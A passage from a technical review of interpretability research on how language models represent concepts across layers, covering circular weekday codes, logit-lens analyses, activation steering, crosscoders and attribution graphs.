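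For sentences that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations also mostly stayed on one day's spoke rather than filling the gaps between spokes. They moved inwards as the odds became more even. At even odds, they were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than activations for sentences that specified a single day.

Gupta and colleagues also examined about 33,000 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday. The activations for each day had a spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Most of this spread came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. To remove that shift, they put each of the seven weekdays at the end of every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The spread fell to 0.23, and the activations formed seven distinct clusters with little sign of movement around the circle.

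This result is compatible with the smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues observed, because they steered at layer 28, close to the output. Changes there affect answer probabilities fairly directly, whereas a change at layer 2 passes through many layers that can amplify or suppress it. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 on the same questions, the response was step-like again. The result also doesn't undermine the early interventions on the circle, because they moved the activation from one weekday to another and didn't rely on the points between them.

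The sensitivity measurements are the weakest part of the case. It is not yet clear why regions of low sensitivity form, or whether they reliably mark natural activations. Part of the sevenfold pattern also came from changes in the scores of weekday words, although a weaker version remained after excluding those words. The experiments on time of day and web text do not depend on the assumption that low sensitivity marks natural activations.

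Weekdays may also be an unusually discrete case, since concepts such as age, temperature and colour have intermediate values. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, studied such concepts in FLUX.1, a family of text-to-image models. They prompted for five ordered stages of a concept, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. The activations for the middle stages did not lie on the straight line between those for the two extremes.

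When steered along a fixed direction, the image barely changed and then jumped to the target. Steering along a curve fitted through the five stages changed the image gradually. In one version of the model, the curve raised a score for how well the change in the image matched the change in the description, from 0.108 to 0.170, and lowered FID, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images, from 47.9 to 28.6. The intermediate points here came from real prompts instead of interpolation, so this is stronger evidence for a continuous curve than the weekday experiments.

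### A circle that the arithmetic does not use

A model might not compute with a circle even if every point on it had a meaning. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in ordinary arithmetic, and later converting 14 to February. It does this instead of rotating August by half a turn around the circle of months, which would also give February.

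They located the addition by copying parts of the activation at the last token from one prompt into another. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change the starting month and the number of months to add separately, with over 95% accuracy. Just after it, the success rate for changing the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, and the result became available. But the circle of months did not appear reliably at that token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition.

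The most direct evidence came from copying activations between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made the model answer an ordinary addition prompt with 14, or sometimes 114. This worked in over 60% of cases, and the model never answered with a month. Sums of 9 and 21 stayed distinct even though both correspond to September, whereas a circle with twelve positions would put them at the same point. When the model answered a months question wrongly, the copied activation still gave the correct sum 63% of the time, so some of the mistakes happened after the addition.

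When adding, the model represents a sum n partly by the coordinates cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), which place it on circles with periods T such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. A group of 28 neurons in layer 18 computes these coordinates for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Feucht and colleagues could steer the answers in all four tasks by changing the coordinates, but only after making the new values ten times larger than the natural ones. Other parts of the activation therefore probably carry the sum too.

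This qualifies the earlier proposal by Engels and colleagues that the circle is the basic unit of computation for such questions. Their interventions show that the model can get its starting value from the circle at the weekday or month token, but not that it finds the answer by moving around the circle. Applying the third test, whether the model uses a representation, therefore requires specifying which step of the computation uses it.

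### Codes with no fixed subspace

Csordás and colleagues found onion codes in a simpler setting. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent network, to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them. The vocabulary had 30 tokens, and the state vector had between 48 and 1,024 dimensions.

In a two-token example of the code, token a is (1, 0), token b is (0, 1), and the state is the sum of the first token at full size and the second at a tenth of that size.

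| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| a, a | (1.1, 0) |
| a, b | (1.0, 0.1) |
| b, a | (0.1, 1.0) |
| b, b | (0, 1.1) |

The first token is easy to read, because it is `a` whenever the first coordinate is above 0.55. No linear probe can read the second token, because all four states lie on one straight line and the second token alternates between `a` and `b` along it. To read the second token, a decoder has to identify the first, subtract its contribution from the state and then see which coordinate of the remainder is larger. The GRU does this one step at a time, since it receives each token it produces as its next input.

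The second token is easier to change than to read, because adding 0.1(a − b) = (0.1, −0.1) turns b into a in the second position, whatever the first token is. Csordás and colleagues used this kind of edit on the real networks, adding the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, scaled by a learned factor for each position. They compared it with an edit that gives each position its own subspace and replaces the contents of that subspace, and with a variant of the subspace edit that stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. The table shows how often each edit made the network produce the intended sequence.

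| Dimensions of the state | Subspace per token | Subspace per pair | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, only the onion edit worked. On the 64-dimensional network, a standard nonlinear probe reading the whole sequence at once also failed, while a probe that read and removed one token at a time was almost perfect. In large networks, each position had its own subspace, so the onion edit's success there does not show that they use an onion code.

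A lack of space could plausibly explain the difference. Giving every token in every position its own direction would take about 300 directions, whereas the onion code needs only 30, used at several scales. Large language models, with their many features in superposition, could face a similar shortage. But an onion code suits a sequence recalled in a fixed order, and it would be awkward for a transformer that needs any item at any time. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers.

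In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (August 2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote that there was no known example of a nonlinearly represented causal variable in a pretrained large language model. A causal variable is an intermediate value in a proposed algorithm, such as the sum 14 in the months question, and changing it experimentally changes the output in the predicted way. They counted the weekday circle as linear because it lies in a flat subspace. By the same standard, the counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is not a counterexample either.

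Some work from 2026 challenges the statement. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) trained a nonlinear function to suppress refusal and found that it became much less effective when restricted to a linear map. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) reports that representations of an instruction in different layers do not combine linearly in their effect on the output. Both results concern how the model responds to changes, and a model can respond nonlinearly to a value that it stores in a flat subspace. Searching directly for a nonlinear variable is also difficult. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) cautions that a sufficiently flexible alignment map, the learned function that assigns a variable its own coordinates, can potentially locate any variable.

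## How a concept changes form from layer to layer

Researchers usually build a probe or a steering vector at one layer. In the months question, however, the sum appeared several layers before the circle of months, so a tool fixed to the earlier layer could have missed the circle. A tool can miss a concept in this way for four reasons:

- The model has not computed the concept yet.
- The concept is present, but not in the form that later layers read.
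- Its direction has changed since the layer where the researcher found it.
- The model has already used the concept and overwritten it.

### A two-step question

The answer to the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" depends on Texas, which the prompt never mentions. Researchers call such an intermediate concept a bridge entity. In the simplest account, the model first finds Texas and then its capital:

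| Part of the network | Token | What a probe can read |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | "Dallas" | Dallas, but not Texas |
| Early to middle layers | "Dallas" | Texas |
| Middle layers | "is" | Texas and the request for a capital, both brought there by attention |
| Late layers | "is" | Austin, with Texas perhaps only faint |

The token position matters as much as the layer. A probe at the word "capital" cannot detect Texas, because attention only carries information forwards and "Dallas" comes later in the prompt.

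In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for this hidden step with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested whether the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" makes the model recall Stevie Wonder internally, and whether the model then uses stored information about his mother. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) shows the transition between the steps in a model with a recurrent architecture. At the token for the second relation (the counterpart of "capital"), the relation's probability begins to fall at layer 6 while the answer's begins to rise. The measurement compares activations with output words, so it could miss the relation if the model still represents it in another form.

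Other models do not fit the table as neatly. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the final answer often becomes readable at the last token as early as the bridge entity does at the starting entity's token, or earlier. If the model needed Texas to find Austin, Texas should become readable first. The model may have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, or the decoding method may detect answers more easily than bridge entities, so the order in which concepts become readable does not establish the order in which the model computes them.

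The best layer also varies from one prompt to the next. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) searches every layer at two token positions and combines the detections. This finds more bridge entities but also creates more chances for false alarms. A 32-layer model gives 64 readings per prompt. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 47% of prompts would produce at least one. The real figure would be lower, since neighbouring layers give similar readings.

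### The logit lens and the Linear Accessibility Profile

The logit lens reads a middle layer as if it were the last one. It takes the activation h at that layer and applies the model's own output step:

word scores = W·Norm(h),

where Norm is the model's final rescaling and the rows of W are the stored vectors for the vocabulary tokens. The lens needs no training. If "Austin" gets the highest score at layer 20, the activation there already points towards that word in the form the output step reads.

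In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Jayadev Billa used the lens to predict where steering would work. The resulting Linear Accessibility Profile has three measurements for each layer:

- **Linear accuracy:** the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct next token first.
- **Probe gap:** the extra accuracy gained by passing h through a small trained MLP before the lens. The MLP computes a correction f(h), and the lens then reads h + f(h).
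- **Sensitivity:** how much a small random change to h alters the output.

Billa first tested five broad families of prompts on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25.

| Family | Model's own accuracy | Lens, best layer | MLP, best layer | Lens first above 10% | MLP first above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences ("Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,") | 77.8% | 71.1% | 95.4% | Layer 19 | Layer 1 |
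| Arithmetic ("2 + 5 =") | 65.7% | 68.6% | 90.4% | Layer 21 | Layer 11 |
| Word changes ("The opposite of hot is") | 62.3% | 51.2% | 64.7% | Layer 18 | Layer 19 |
| Analogies ("hot is to cold as big is to") | 71.6% | 45.1% | 62.9% | Layer 17 | Layer 20 |
| Geography ("Paris is the capital of") | 60.1% | 28.0% | 100% | Layer 22 | Layer 7 |

The lens scored zero in all five families up to layer 15. For arithmetic it still scored zero at layer 18, where the MLP gave the right answer for 88% of prompts. The effect of steering with a difference of means tracked the lens's accuracy rather than the MLP's. Steering had almost no effect at layer 13, the middle of the network, but at layer 22 a vector from London to Paris made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

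To compare concepts more fairly, Billa built 25 families with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" or "Asia". The families used matched templates and about 88 prompts per answer. Steering results were available for 24 of them, and the table shows five of these in Gemma-2-2B.

| Answers | Best lens accuracy | Largest rise in the target word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia | 41% | 0.198 |
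| solid, liquid | 21% | 0.146 |
| plant, animal | 49% | 0.038 |
| even, odd | 27% | 0.006 |
| ancient, modern | 0% | 0.000 |

Across the families, the rank correlation between the best lens accuracy and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The correlation is this high partly because some families have values near zero on both measures. Among families with a lens accuracy above 10%, it fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the two Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B. These figures come from only 9 to 14 families per model.

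Screening for this kind of steering with the lens therefore takes little compute, but Billa measured success only by the probability of a single next word. A vector added near the output can make "Paris" more likely by pointing in that word's output direction, without changing what the model represents about Big Ben.

The choice of layer is also less certain. Lens accuracy and steering effects both grow with depth, and in the five broad families their correlation fell to 0.51 after Billa controlled for depth. For geography, the lens scored highest at the final layer, where steering had only 0.1% of its best effect. Choosing the layer by lens accuracy gave the right one once the final layer was excluded.

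### What a zero on the logit lens means

A concept can be linearly encoded even when the MLP detects it and the lens does not, although Billa concludes that such a concept is nonlinearly encoded. For example, suppose the output vectors are (1, 0) for "yes" and (−1, 0) for "no". An early layer writes the answer along the second coordinate, as (0, 1) or (0, −1), and a later layer copies the second coordinate into the first.

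At the early layer, the lens gives both words a score of zero. But a linear probe on the second coordinate reads the answer perfectly, and adding (0, 2) turns "no" into "yes" because the later layer copies the change. A zero score on the lens shows only that the concept is not aligned with the output matrix. The concept may still be linearly encoded and steerable. Billa's explanation for the correlation assumes the output step is roughly linear and omits the layers between the intervention and the output, so it applies best to late layers.

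The tuned lens provides direct evidence of misalignment. It adds a learned matrix and offset for each layer, trained to make the lens's predictions match the model's final ones. In Gemma-2-2B, this raised geography accuracy at layer 22 from 26% to 70%. Apart from the normalisation, the correction is linear, so much of what the plain lens missed there was linearly readable. Across the families, the tuned lens detected concepts two to five layers earlier than the plain lens, but still later than the MLP. Billa takes the remaining gap as evidence of nonlinear encoding. But a single matrix trained on general web text for the whole vocabulary may not be the best linear reader for capitals or sums.

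The Jacobian lens is also meant to account for the later layers. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* defines the method as applying a Jacobian before the final normalisation and output matrix. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes at one layer affect a later one.

Billa also trained logistic probes, which are linear, and they scored above 93% at every layer in all five families. But these probes only separated two groups. If the groups were the steering target and all other answers, as the set-up suggests, always choosing the larger group would score 88 to 99%. A better test would be to train a linear probe and the MLP on the same prompts with the same full set of answers.

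The MLP's score has a different problem, because a flexible probe can supply answers that the model has not computed. This may have happened in geography, where the MLP scored 100% although the model itself answered only 60.1% correctly. On the sequence prompts, the MLP could get from "Wednesday," to "Thursday" at layer 1 with only a trace of the last weekday, if it had learned which day follows which. Billa trained the MLP on 80% of the prompts, and the formula for its score, as written, averages over all the prompts, including those used for training.

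A probe may beat the model's own accuracy without computing the answers itself, though. The tuned lens also exceeded the model on geography, and Billa did not train it on these prompts. In RWKV-1.6B, even the untrained lens reached 71% at one layer, while the model answered 50.5% correctly. Middle layers can apparently hold some correct answers that later layers override. This could explain part of the MLP's advantage, but a perfect score is still suspicious.

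Billa suggests SAE steering as a nonlinear remedy for cases where the MLP succeeds and the lens fails. But each SAE latent writes along one fixed direction, so increasing it still steers along a line, though perhaps a more useful one than the difference of means. SAE steering also still depends on depth. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, reproduced basic SAE steering in Llama 3.1 and found it sensitive to the choice of layer, the strength and the context.

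### How fast directions rotate

A concept that is linearly readable throughout the network may still change direction between layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared each concept's main direction at the start and end of the range of layers in which it forms. Across 493 concept-model pairs, the average cosine similarity was 0.285, and 91.5% of pairs were below 0.5. On average, a vector taken from the start would therefore have less than a third of its length along the direction at the end.

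Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, measured how quickly a concept's direction changes across layers. They used nine methods to build steering vectors for risk-taking in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The similarity between a vector and its counterpart two layers away was about 0.5, ignoring sign. At eight layers apart, it was close to chance, which is about 0.01 in 4,096 dimensions.

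One vector was an exception: its similarity was 0.4 to 0.5 even between layers 14 to 16 apart. Kocielnik and colleagues made it by asking the model to play bold or cautious characters and averaging activations over its replies. Most of the other vectors came from a single token position. Averaging over many generated tokens may remove details specific to one layer, but the study did not test this.

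Vectors in other studies are more stable. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors built to make a model's written reasoning more faithful for different kinds of hint in the prompt. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four vectors had similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 to one another, although they came from layers as far apart as 12 and 41, so the figure of eight layers is not a general rule.

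*Representations in Motion* (2026) compares truth directions under two conditions and reports as "rotation" how much their similarity drops from early to late layers. This drop would be zero if both directions rotated together, so it doesn't measure how far either direction rotates between layers.

When a concept's direction changes between layers, the old direction can still be present, because layers add to the residual stream. Suppose the difference between two classes has length 1 at an early layer, and later layers add a perpendicular difference of length 5. The cosine between the old and new difference vectors is then 1/√26, or about 0.20, but the original component is unchanged. A probe trained at the early layer could still work at the later one, provided that other activity along its direction has not grown too much.

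Averaging a concept's directions across layers can do more damage than the rotation does. Suppose a concept's directions at eight layers are perpendicular unit vectors. Their average has length 1/√8 ≈ 0.35, and its dot product with each of them is 1/8, so adding it at any one layer moves the activation an eighth as far along that layer's direction as adding the layer's own vector would. Scaling the average back to length one raises this to about a third, but the rest of the vector lies along the other layers' directions.

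Kocielnik and colleagues compared two vectors at each layer and averaged the cosines. The result was about eight times larger than when they averaged the vectors first and then compared them. They attribute the gap to rotation, but rotation alone doesn't fully explain it. If two concepts rotate together through perpendicular directions and keep the same angle at each layer, their averages keep that angle too. The signs of the cosines, the lengths of the vectors or the overlaps between different layers must also contribute. Comparing the vectors within each layer avoids all of these problems.

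### Steering at several layers

Steering each layer with its own vector can account for changes in a concept's direction with depth, but adding vectors at more layers also increases the total push, because a vector added at one layer stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. Kocielnik and colleagues kept the strength per layer constant and reduced the number of layers. With about three quarters of the layers, 85% of the steering effect remained, and with about half, 61% remained. They conclude that most of the difference comes from the total push.

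*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) also supports this explanation. The study found that an SAE latent at layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B had similar latents in neighbouring layers, but their similarity to it and their steering effects tended to fade with distance. Yet adding the layer-28 vector itself at earlier layers worked about as well as adding it at layer 28. Early steering can therefore work because the vector carries forward to a later layer where it is used, whether or not the early layer represents the concept that way.

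Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, tried to select directions that belong together across layers. They used SAEs at four layers of Gemma-2-2B and five of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

1. Link a latent to one in the next chosen layer if both are active on the same prompt and their directions have a cosine above 0.10.
2. Keep the 30 links that most favour prompts with the target behaviour over contrasting prompts.
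3. Average the directions of the linked latents within each layer.
4. Add each layer's average to its activations, using one strength for all layers.

The table shows how much each method reduced the probability of toxicity, anger or sycophancy (agreement with the user's stated view). Contrastive activation addition (CAA) steers with a difference of means. Saadatinia and colleagues accepted a result only if the reduction was at least 0.02 and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, stayed between 0.01 and 1.5 times its original value. A dash means no tested setting qualified.

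| Model and task | CircuitSteer | CAA, one layer | CAA, several layers | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxic web prompts | 0.113 | 0.022 | 0.070 | 0.119 |
| Gemma, toxic comments | 0.072 | – | – | 0.027 |
| Gemma, anger | 0.135 | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.230 |
| Gemma, sycophancy | 0.057 | – | – | – |
| Llama, toxic web prompts | 0.128 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.125 |
| Llama, toxic comments | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.077 |
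| Llama, anger | 0.091 | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.147 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 0.156 | – | – | 0.356 |

CircuitSteer was the only method with an acceptable result in every row, but it had the largest effect in only three. Its reduction for toxic comments in Llama was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The perplexity limits also allow very low values, and text that predictable may be repetitive.

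The comparison with multi-layer CAA varies both the method and the choice of layers, because CAA acted on the last three layers while CircuitSteer's layers were spread through the network. In a follow-up on Gemma, Saadatinia and colleagues applied both methods at the same four layers. On toxic web prompts, CAA now had the larger peak effect, 0.232 against 0.113. However, only two of its seven steering strengths kept perplexity within the limits, while all seven of CircuitSteer's did. On sycophancy, none of CAA's non-zero strengths was acceptable.

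They then varied the number of layers at a fixed strength per layer. Going from one layer to four raised CircuitSteer's reduction in toxicity from 0.040 to 0.086. CAA already reached 0.101 with one layer, and adding more layers only raised its perplexity from 1.3 to 6.4 times the original. CAA's steering seems to have become too strong, since each added layer increased the total push. The same strength setting may also push the model by different amounts in the two methods, because their vectors can differ in length.

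Removing parts of CircuitSteer gives a more direct view of what matters. For these tests, Saadatinia and colleagues used one fixed strength per model.

| Version | Gemma, toxicity | Llama, toxicity | Llama, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.075 | 0.090 | 0.128 |
| No alignment requirement | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.093 |
| Only opposed directions | 0.046 | 0.024 | 0.043 |
| Random projection instead of the SAE | 0.062 | – | – |
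| One middle layer | 0.057 | 0.090 | 0.193 |

In Llama, the single-layer version matched the full method on toxicity and beat it on sycophancy, where it also raised perplexity less. The full method was needed for acceptable text only on Gemma's sycophancy task. Dropping the geometric alignment requirement improved the result for toxicity in Gemma, although Saadatinia and colleagues call alignment necessary. Changing the cosine threshold from 0.05 to 0.30 made no measurable difference. Still, directions that oppose each other seem to interfere.

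The method is useful for steering a model without ruining its text. On harmless prompts, it raised Gemma's median perplexity from 27.5 to 30.4, while single-layer CAA raised it to between 41.8 and 46.0. But a well-chosen direction and moderate steering strength explain the results better than the idea that the concept can only be controlled at several layers together. A test of that idea would hold the total steering strength constant and vary only the number of layers it is spread across.

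Kocielnik and colleagues have better evidence that later layers transform what a steering vector adds. They built two families of vectors that made models take more risks, one from instructions and the other from the models' own choices. When they removed one family's directions from the other's vectors before steering, 92% of the effect remained. When they instead removed those directions from the activations at every layer and token, 61% of the effect remained for the instruction vectors and 40% for the choice vectors.

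The steering vectors barely overlapped with the removed directions at the start, so later layers probably converted part of the steering into those directions. Those directions could represent risk, or the model could use them to produce any numerical answer. In a related test on questionnaires, removing directions for wording and answer format also changed the models' answers when there was no steering.

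## Dictionaries that span several layers

CircuitSteer linked latents from SAEs trained separately for each layer. Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders instead learn a single dictionary for many layers, so one latent can stand for a concept throughout the network. How well this works depends partly on why the concept occupies several layers.

### One computation spread over several layers

In cross-layer superposition, several layers compute a feature jointly, and no single layer contains the whole computation. A simple construction starts from one MLP layer that computes universal AND, the AND of every pair of input features:

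1. Reserve one part of the residual stream for the input features and a perpendicular part for the ANDs.
2. Distribute the layer's neurons at random over many MLP layers.
3. Let each neuron read only from the input part and write only to the output part.

No neuron takes another neuron's output as input, so it makes no difference which layer a neuron is in. After the last layer, the ANDs are the same as if one large layer had computed them, but they are incomplete before then.

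The four classes of neurons in Newgas's trained circuit illustrate an incomplete AND. Suppose classes A and B1 are in layer 5, and classes B2 and C are in layer 6. The readout 4(A + C − B1 − B2) is then the sum of 4(A − B1) from layer 5 and 4(C − B2) from layer 6.

| | Neither present | Only x₁ | Only x₂ | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 adds 4(A − B1) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Layer 6 adds 4(C − B2) | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
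| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A probe between the two layers would find a feature that responds when only x₂ is active and responds more strongly when both inputs are. This feature describes the activation correctly, but it is only an intermediate step in computing the AND.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, argue that transformers could easily come to compute a concept over several layers. All layers add to the same residual stream, so neighbouring layers can act almost in parallel, especially when the model has more layers than the computation has steps.

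If layer 5 computes the whole AND and later layers leave it in place, an SAE at any later layer can find it, but training a separate SAE for each layer produces duplicate latents. In a hypothetical example from Lindsey and colleagues, two features are present at five successive layers, and their AND is present at the last three. Separate SAEs would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents to describe these three concepts.

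### What a crosscoder merges

A crosscoder computes one strength for each latent from the activations at all the layers it covers:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ(1)·h(1) + eᵢ(2)·h(2) + … + bᵢ).

Here h(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ, and eᵢ(ℓ) is the latent's encoder vector for that layer. The crosscoder then rebuilds each layer's activation from the same strengths, but with a separate direction dᵢ(ℓ) for each layer:

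ĥ(ℓ) = c(ℓ) + f₁d₁(ℓ) + f₂d₂(ℓ) + …

Training minimises the squared error summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

Σ |h(ℓ) − ĥ(ℓ)|² + λ Σ fᵢ(|dᵢ(1)| + |dᵢ(2)| + …).

The penalty for each latent is its strength times the total length of its directions. A latent with directions of length 1 in four layers adds the same penalty as four equally strong latents with one such direction each. Merging the four leaves the penalty unchanged but frees three dictionary entries for other concepts.

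A crosscoder can use one latent for a concept across layers even when the concept's direction rotates, because it matches layers by the inputs on which the latent is active. Matching the latents of separate SAEs after training is difficult because of random differences between training runs. A crosscoder trained on MLP outputs could also add the two parts of the AND from layers 5 and 6, whereas a dictionary trained on only one of those outputs would receive only one part.

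Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with separate SAEs on an 18-layer language model. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a lower loss, which indicates that the layers share a good deal of structure. But at large training budgets, it needed about twice as much compute as the separate SAEs to reach the same loss.

Most of the crosscoder's latents had their longest direction at one layer and gradually shorter ones before and after it. Each latent's direction was more similar across layers than chance would predict, but it still changed substantially. The gradual growth is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but it could also mean that one layer produces the feature and the next amplifies it. Lindsey and colleagues say that distinguishing the two would probably require tracing the circuit.

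### Which layers drive a latent

A latent may write to many layers but depend on only a few. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured both in crosscoders with 16,384 latents, trained on the residual stream at eight points in the middle of four small language models. Their first measure, norm coherence, is the total length of a latent's decoder directions divided by the length of the longest:

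norm coherence = Σ |dᵢ(ℓ)| / max |dᵢ(ℓ)|.

Functional coherence uses the same formula but replaces each length with the average relative change in the latent's strength caused by setting the crosscoder's input from that layer to zero. Both measures range from 1, when only one layer contributes, to 8, when all layers contribute equally.

In Pythia-410M, standard crosscoders had an average norm coherence above 7 but a functional coherence of about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that one or two layers drive a typical latent, even though its decoder weights are spread almost evenly across layers.

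A latent can have a functional coherence of about 2 even when it depends on more than two layers. If zeroing one layer changes the strength by 90% and zeroing each of the other seven changes it by 15%, the result is (0.9 + 7 × 0.15)/0.9 ≈ 2.2. A low value is not always a fault, because contributions accumulate in the residual stream and a latent can read a finished feature from one late layer even if several layers computed it.

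Their alternative, the fmxcoder, makes two changes. The first ties the layers together. In a standard crosscoder, the directions of a latent at different layers are independent parameters. An fmxcoder instead computes the weight for activation entry j, latent i and layer ℓ as

trace(G₁(j) G₂(i) G₃(ℓ)),

where the three factors are small learned matrices and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. All latents share the layer matrices G₃(ℓ), so a change in one layer's matrix affects every latent.

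The second change is layer masking. During training, each layer's input has a 5% chance of being set to zero, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight activations. A latent that depends on a single layer fails whenever that layer is masked.

Demou and colleagues roughly doubled functional coherence by combining the two changes, but factorisation alone did not raise it. The table gives the average F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy, out of 100) for latents used as detectors in six text-classification tasks.

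| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder, no masking | fmxcoder, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Both versions beat the separate SAEs, and the version without masking did best on every model. Dependence on a wider range of layers therefore cannot explain the gain in detection, which seems to come from the shared parameters.

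The fmxcoders also had 25 to 50% lower squared reconstruction error than standard crosscoders. On Gemma-2-2B, their error was still higher than the SAEs' error (2.07 with masking, against 1.58).

Masking may still favour more meaningful latents. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma-2-2B, latents with high functional coherence responded to groups such as US states and cities, while those with the lowest responded to digits or closing brackets. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, identified 3,319 latents with a shared meaning in this fmxcoder and 405 in the standard crosscoder. Across the four models, the increase was 3- to 13-fold. Demou and colleagues caution that such a judge does not always reliably separate meaning from grammar. Each result also comes from one training run, and the main experiments do not test whether changing a latent changes the model's behaviour.

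### From cross-layer transcoders to attribution graphs

To trace a computation, researchers also need to know how one latent affects another. This is difficult with SAEs because a nonlinear MLP lies between the latents of one layer and those of the next. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts the MLP's output from its input, and it avoids the problem by replacing the MLP.

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If aᵢ is a latent's strength, the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is the sum of aᵢdᵢ(ℓ) over all latents that read at layer ℓ or earlier.

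In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest CLT replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases.

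This is too inaccurate to explain individual answers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a more exact replacement for one prompt at a time:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, normalisation factors and MLP outputs.
2. Replace the MLPs with the CLT, keeping the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values.
3. At each layer and token position, add the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's prediction. These fixed corrections are called error nodes.
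4. For each pair of active latents, calculate the direct effect of the earlier latent s on the input of the later latent t. This is aₛwₛₜ, the strength of s times the weight of the link.
5. Keep the latents and links that most influence the answer.

If we ignore attention, wₛₜ for two latents s and t at the same position is the dot product of t's encoder vector with the sum of s's decoder vectors at the layers in between. Attention adds other paths, including paths between positions. When the attention patterns and normalisation are held fixed, every path is linear, so the effects add up to t's total input before its threshold.

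The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from the prompt to the answer. By default, step 5 removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by only 20%. The replacement's output exactly matches the original only because the error nodes supply whatever the CLT missed, so the match is not evidence that the CLT has found the right mechanism.

### Conjunctions and intermediate steps in a graph

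For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph for the 18-layer model contains a latent in layer 1 that already responds to the full name. One path leads from Michael Jordan to basketball, and another leads from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general. Suppressing the latents on either path had a large effect on the prediction "basketball" but a smaller effect on the latents on the other path, which is evidence that the two paths run in parallel.

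Addition gives a clearer example of a conjunction. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, some latents are active only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. These activate other latents for sums ending in 5, while a separate path estimates the size of the sum. Together, the two paths give 95.

The intermediate step is necessary because a latent applies its threshold to a weighted sum. Suppose its input for x + y is p(x) + q(y) + b. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the latent is active for both of the first two, it must also be active for at least one of the second two, which sum to 4 and 6. So no latent can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, for the same reason that no linear probe can read XOR.

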